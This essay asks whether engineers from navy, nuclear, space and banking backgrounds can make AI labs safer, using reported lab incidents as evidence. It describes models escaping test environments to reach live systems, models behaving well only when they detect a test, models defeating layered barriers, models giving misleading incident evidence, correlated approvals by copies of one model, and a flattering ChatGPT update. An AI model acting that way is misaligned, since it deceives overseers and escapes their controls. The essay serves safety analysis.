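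Hiring people from the navy was not enough either. All four operators on duty when the Three Mile Island accident began had served on nuclear vessels. Their training had taught them not to let the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, fill up with water. When it appeared to be filling, they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. This habit, which they brought from the navy, proved harmful in a large commercial reactor. After the accident, the industry gained an institution in which navy veterans could inspect other companies' plants and put pressure on their chief executives.

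### The loss of Columbia

NASA had plenty of experienced engineers when the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

Foam had broken off on most earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried several times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe.

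The Board also criticised NASA for being insular and too sure of itself to learn much from others. It contrasted NASA with the navy, whose reactor programme had taught more than 5,000 of its own people the lessons of Challenger, the shuttle that NASA lost in 1986.

Long experience can make people less careful if they take each safe flight as evidence that the danger is small. An engineer from a mature industry may bring this habit with her. Some NASA engineers saw the danger but couldn't make managers act on it, and hiring more engineers like them would not have solved that problem.

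The navy dealt with the problem of authority after losing a submarine. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, it lost about one submarine every three years to accidents from 1915 to 1963, when the Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Within 54 days it had set up a safety system called SUBSAFE. Programme managers, who answer for cost and schedule, can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another group enforces the safety rules. By 2011 the navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines, though the uncertified Scorpion sank in 1968. At the old rate it would have lost about 16. Part of the difference must be due to better submarines, since those of 1915 were far more dangerous. But insiders built SUBSAFE, in response to a disaster.

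The commission also notes that BP reported a fall of about 75% in injuries and spills since 1999. During those years an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, but had neglected process safety, which means preventing fires, leaks and explosions. An AI lab could make a similar mistake by treating excellent uptime as evidence that it controls its most dangerous models well.

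### What has gone wrong at AI labs

An engineer from a bank or a payments company would recognise most of the failures that labs have described in public. On 11 December 2024, for example, OpenAI's services were down for more than four hours. According to its review, engineers had installed a monitoring program that made thousands of servers send demanding requests to the system that controls them. Tests on a smaller group of servers had shown no problem. The overload locked engineers out of the controls they needed to remove the program. OpenAI said it would improve its staged releases and give engineers emergency access to those controls.

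Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its model Claude gave worse answers for several weeks that summer. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for a different purpose. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change it affected 16% in the worst hour. The company's tests did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Even an ordinary fault can be harder to detect at an AI lab than at a payments company, because a slightly worse model is harder to notice than a server that is down.

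Anthropic had a harder time in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* lists periodic outages, complaints about the quality of its models, and a software update that accidentally exposed internal files of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company was also investigating reports that a few unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model it had withheld because of its hacking ability. Change control might have caught the faulty update, and stricter access limits might have kept those users out of Mythos. Axios connects the outages with demand that had outgrown Anthropic's computing capacity, which reliability engineers can ration but not expand.

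In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had given the models access to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) adds that the intrusions had gone undetected earlier in the year. Banks and hospitals have configuration errors too, and an engineer from either would know to check a network's connections before a test and monitor them during it.

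OpenAI had reported a similar incident days before, in which its agent found a vulnerability, broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The standard check would not have been enough in that case, because nobody had known about the vulnerability.

### Cathedral's intrusion

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and other news reports.

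The two companies disagree about what the intrusion shows. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relays both accounts from The Washington Post.

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agents reached | Meeting records, salary and job-offer details, and internal chats about advanced models | Limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but no model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with its models |
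| What it shows | Weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |
| How Cathedral behaved | It kept its access to data to a minimum | It broke some of the bounty's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done |

Anthropic added that Cathedral had tried and failed for several days to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the third-party tools. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic was about to list its shares.

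Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the newspaper. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he said many companies struggle with this. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the software it wrote held up well, and the weakness was in the products it bought. Banks have long had to check their suppliers' security, so someone from banking could help to close this gap. But Anthropic had employed a security chief from Google since 2023, so one experienced executive is evidently not enough to close every gap.

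### What experienced hires report

Calvin French-Owen, who co-founded the software company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to the summer of 2025, while it grew from about 1,000 employees to more than 3,000. His memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), describes "a very significant Meta → OpenAI pipeline" among the engineers. He writes that most of the infrastructure specialists he saw arrive from Meta and Instagram were strong, and that parts of OpenAI's systems came to resemble Meta's. Engineers had rebuilt a version of TAO, Meta's system for storing the connections between users and their posts, and were working on a common way to handle logins.

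French-Owen also describes problems caused by rapid growth. Teams had written about half a dozen separate libraries for the same few jobs. The codebase mixed work by ten-year Google veterans with throwaway experiments by new PhDs, and the automatic checks on new code failed more often than he expected. He learned that a large group of programmers needs more guardrails, such as tools that are hard to misuse. Colleagues were working hard on these problems, and he thought OpenAI would benefit from the senior leaders it was hiring from outside.

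This is useful evidence that newcomers brought methods with them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI became more reliable as a result. French-Owen gives no failure rates from before and after the Meta engineers arrived. A comparison would also have to account for growth, since a service with ten times as many users can have more total failures even if its engineers have become much better at preventing them.

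A lab could get a fairer measure by introducing a practice such as staged release in some teams a few months before others. It could then compare the share of changes that cause a failure between the two groups, and how long each takes to notice and reverse faulty changes. For access limits, it could count how many people and programs can copy a model's weights. The lab would learn little about catastrophic risk from these figures, but it would learn whether the imported practice did what its supporters expected.

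Anthropic is recruiting weapons specialists in a more direct attempt to gain knowledge its founders lack. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company advertised for analysts of nuclear and radiological harms, chemicals and explosives, and financial fraud, with salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. The jobs involve no coding, but applicants need practical expertise and the ability to think like someone trying to get past the company's defences.

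An explosives expert may see that a series of innocent-looking questions adds up to a plan for a bomb. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years but never handled explosives could easily miss it. But these specialists mainly address people's misuse of a model, which is a different problem from a model that pursues aims of its own.

### A taste for fast release

Consumer software companies developed many of these practices to release products faster. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that under an error budget, engineers accept a set amount of failure, rather than aiming for zero outages, so that they can release as many new features as possible. An outage becomes "an expected part of the process of innovation". When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower reliability target than its business products because YouTube needed to change quickly.

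A monthly error budget makes sense for video, where the company can fix a bad release and users lose little, but it makes less sense for a safeguard. Suppose a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent works 99.9% of the time, and all its failures that month come in a single 43-minute gap. Someone who tries once a minute could get 43 answers, and the next month's budget would not undo any of them.

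The practice lets engineers treat some failures as more serious than others. Google contrasts a contacts service that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. It would shut down the whole service in the second case until engineers had fixed the fault. A lab could likewise use an error budget for slow responses but tolerate no theft of a model. Engineers who have spent their careers on low-stakes failures may apply the looser rule out of habit.

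Staged release has a related weakness, because it can only catch what the team measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later wrote that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. It went ahead because of the trial results. The process worked as it would for an online shop, but users' approval was a bad measure of this fault because people tend to like flattery.

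French-Owen partly supports the worry about speed. He compares OpenAI to early Meta, with its popular product, immature infrastructure and "desire to move really quickly". His team built the coding agent Codex in seven weeks, and five of them stayed up until four in the morning before the launch to get the main system ready. But he doesn't blame the former Meta employees for this pace, and says the company felt pressure to launch a coding agent. A lab in a race would want to move fast no matter whom it hired. Without canary releases and the ability to roll back changes, it would probably still release things quickly, but less safely.

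A hire's previous industry matters a good deal. Most of the labs' best-known senior hires came from internet and software companies. An engineer from an airline or a nuclear plant would be accustomed to proving that something is safe before using it, but might find a lab's pace unacceptable.

### Dangers nobody has seen before

The first large nuclear reactor suggests that experience from older industries can help against a danger with no precedent. In 1942 the chemical company DuPont agreed to build the plants that would make plutonium for the American atomic bomb. Its engineers knew little about reactors, so they relied on what they knew about chemical plants. Blandford and May describe how the engineers put several independent barriers between the workers and the radioactive material, an approach now known as defence in depth.

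DuPont's engineers also left a margin for error. The physicists' design for the reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, called for about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont built 2,004, which some of the physicists thought wasteful. Soon after the reactor started in September 1944, it shut down on its own because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons a reactor needs. Nobody had allowed for this. The engineers could overcome the effect by loading the additional channels with fuel. They had built those channels because their work in another industry had taught them to expect unforeseen problems in new plants.

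Xenon doesn't look for gaps in a safety system, though, and an AI model might. Suppose a lab has three barriers, each of which stops 90% of a model's attempts to get out of a test environment. If they fail independently, an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that in 2% of cases the model finds a method that defeats all three. The chance of success becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

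That is about 21 times as high, although each barrier looks almost as good as before when the lab tests it alone.

Routines that depend on seeing failures also work less well when a model misbehaves deliberately. A canary release reveals a fault only if the fault appears while engineers are watching, and a model that recognises a test could behave well until it ends. A blameless review relies on honest accounts from people, but some of the evidence about an incident may come from the model that caused it.

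Even so, older industries have experience with insiders who cheat and hide it. Banks limit what each employee can do, require two people to approve large payments and keep records that staff can't alter. These controls don't depend on knowing why somebody misbehaves, so they should restrain a dishonest model as well as a dishonest employee. A payments engineer may be more useful here than a researcher who has thought about AI catastrophe for years but has never had to detect fraud.

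Controls from mature industries will need some changes. Requiring two approvals works because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way, but if copies of one model write and approve a change, their errors could be almost perfectly correlated. A bank also knows roughly what a clerk can do, while a lab may be testing a model to find out what it can do.

| Problem | Practice from older industries | How well it probably transfers |
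| --- | --- | --- |
| A faulty change takes the service down | Canaries, on-call duty, quick reversal | Very well |
| An intruder gets in through a supplier's software | Supplier checks, least-privilege access | Very well |
| A user seeks help with a weapon | Specialists who recognise the danger signs | Fairly well, if their knowledge shapes the model's safeguards |
| A model under test reaches the internet | Isolated networks, independent barriers | Partly, since the model may find flaws that engineers don't know about |
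| A model behaves well only when it detects a test | Controls against insider fraud | Uncertain: access limits help, but test results may mislead |

Engineers from mature industries could do a lot about the top rows soon after joining. They would need to work on the bottom rows with researchers who study how models behave, because neither group knows enough alone. The researchers can explain how a model might fool a test, and the payments engineer can ask what the model could still reach if it did.
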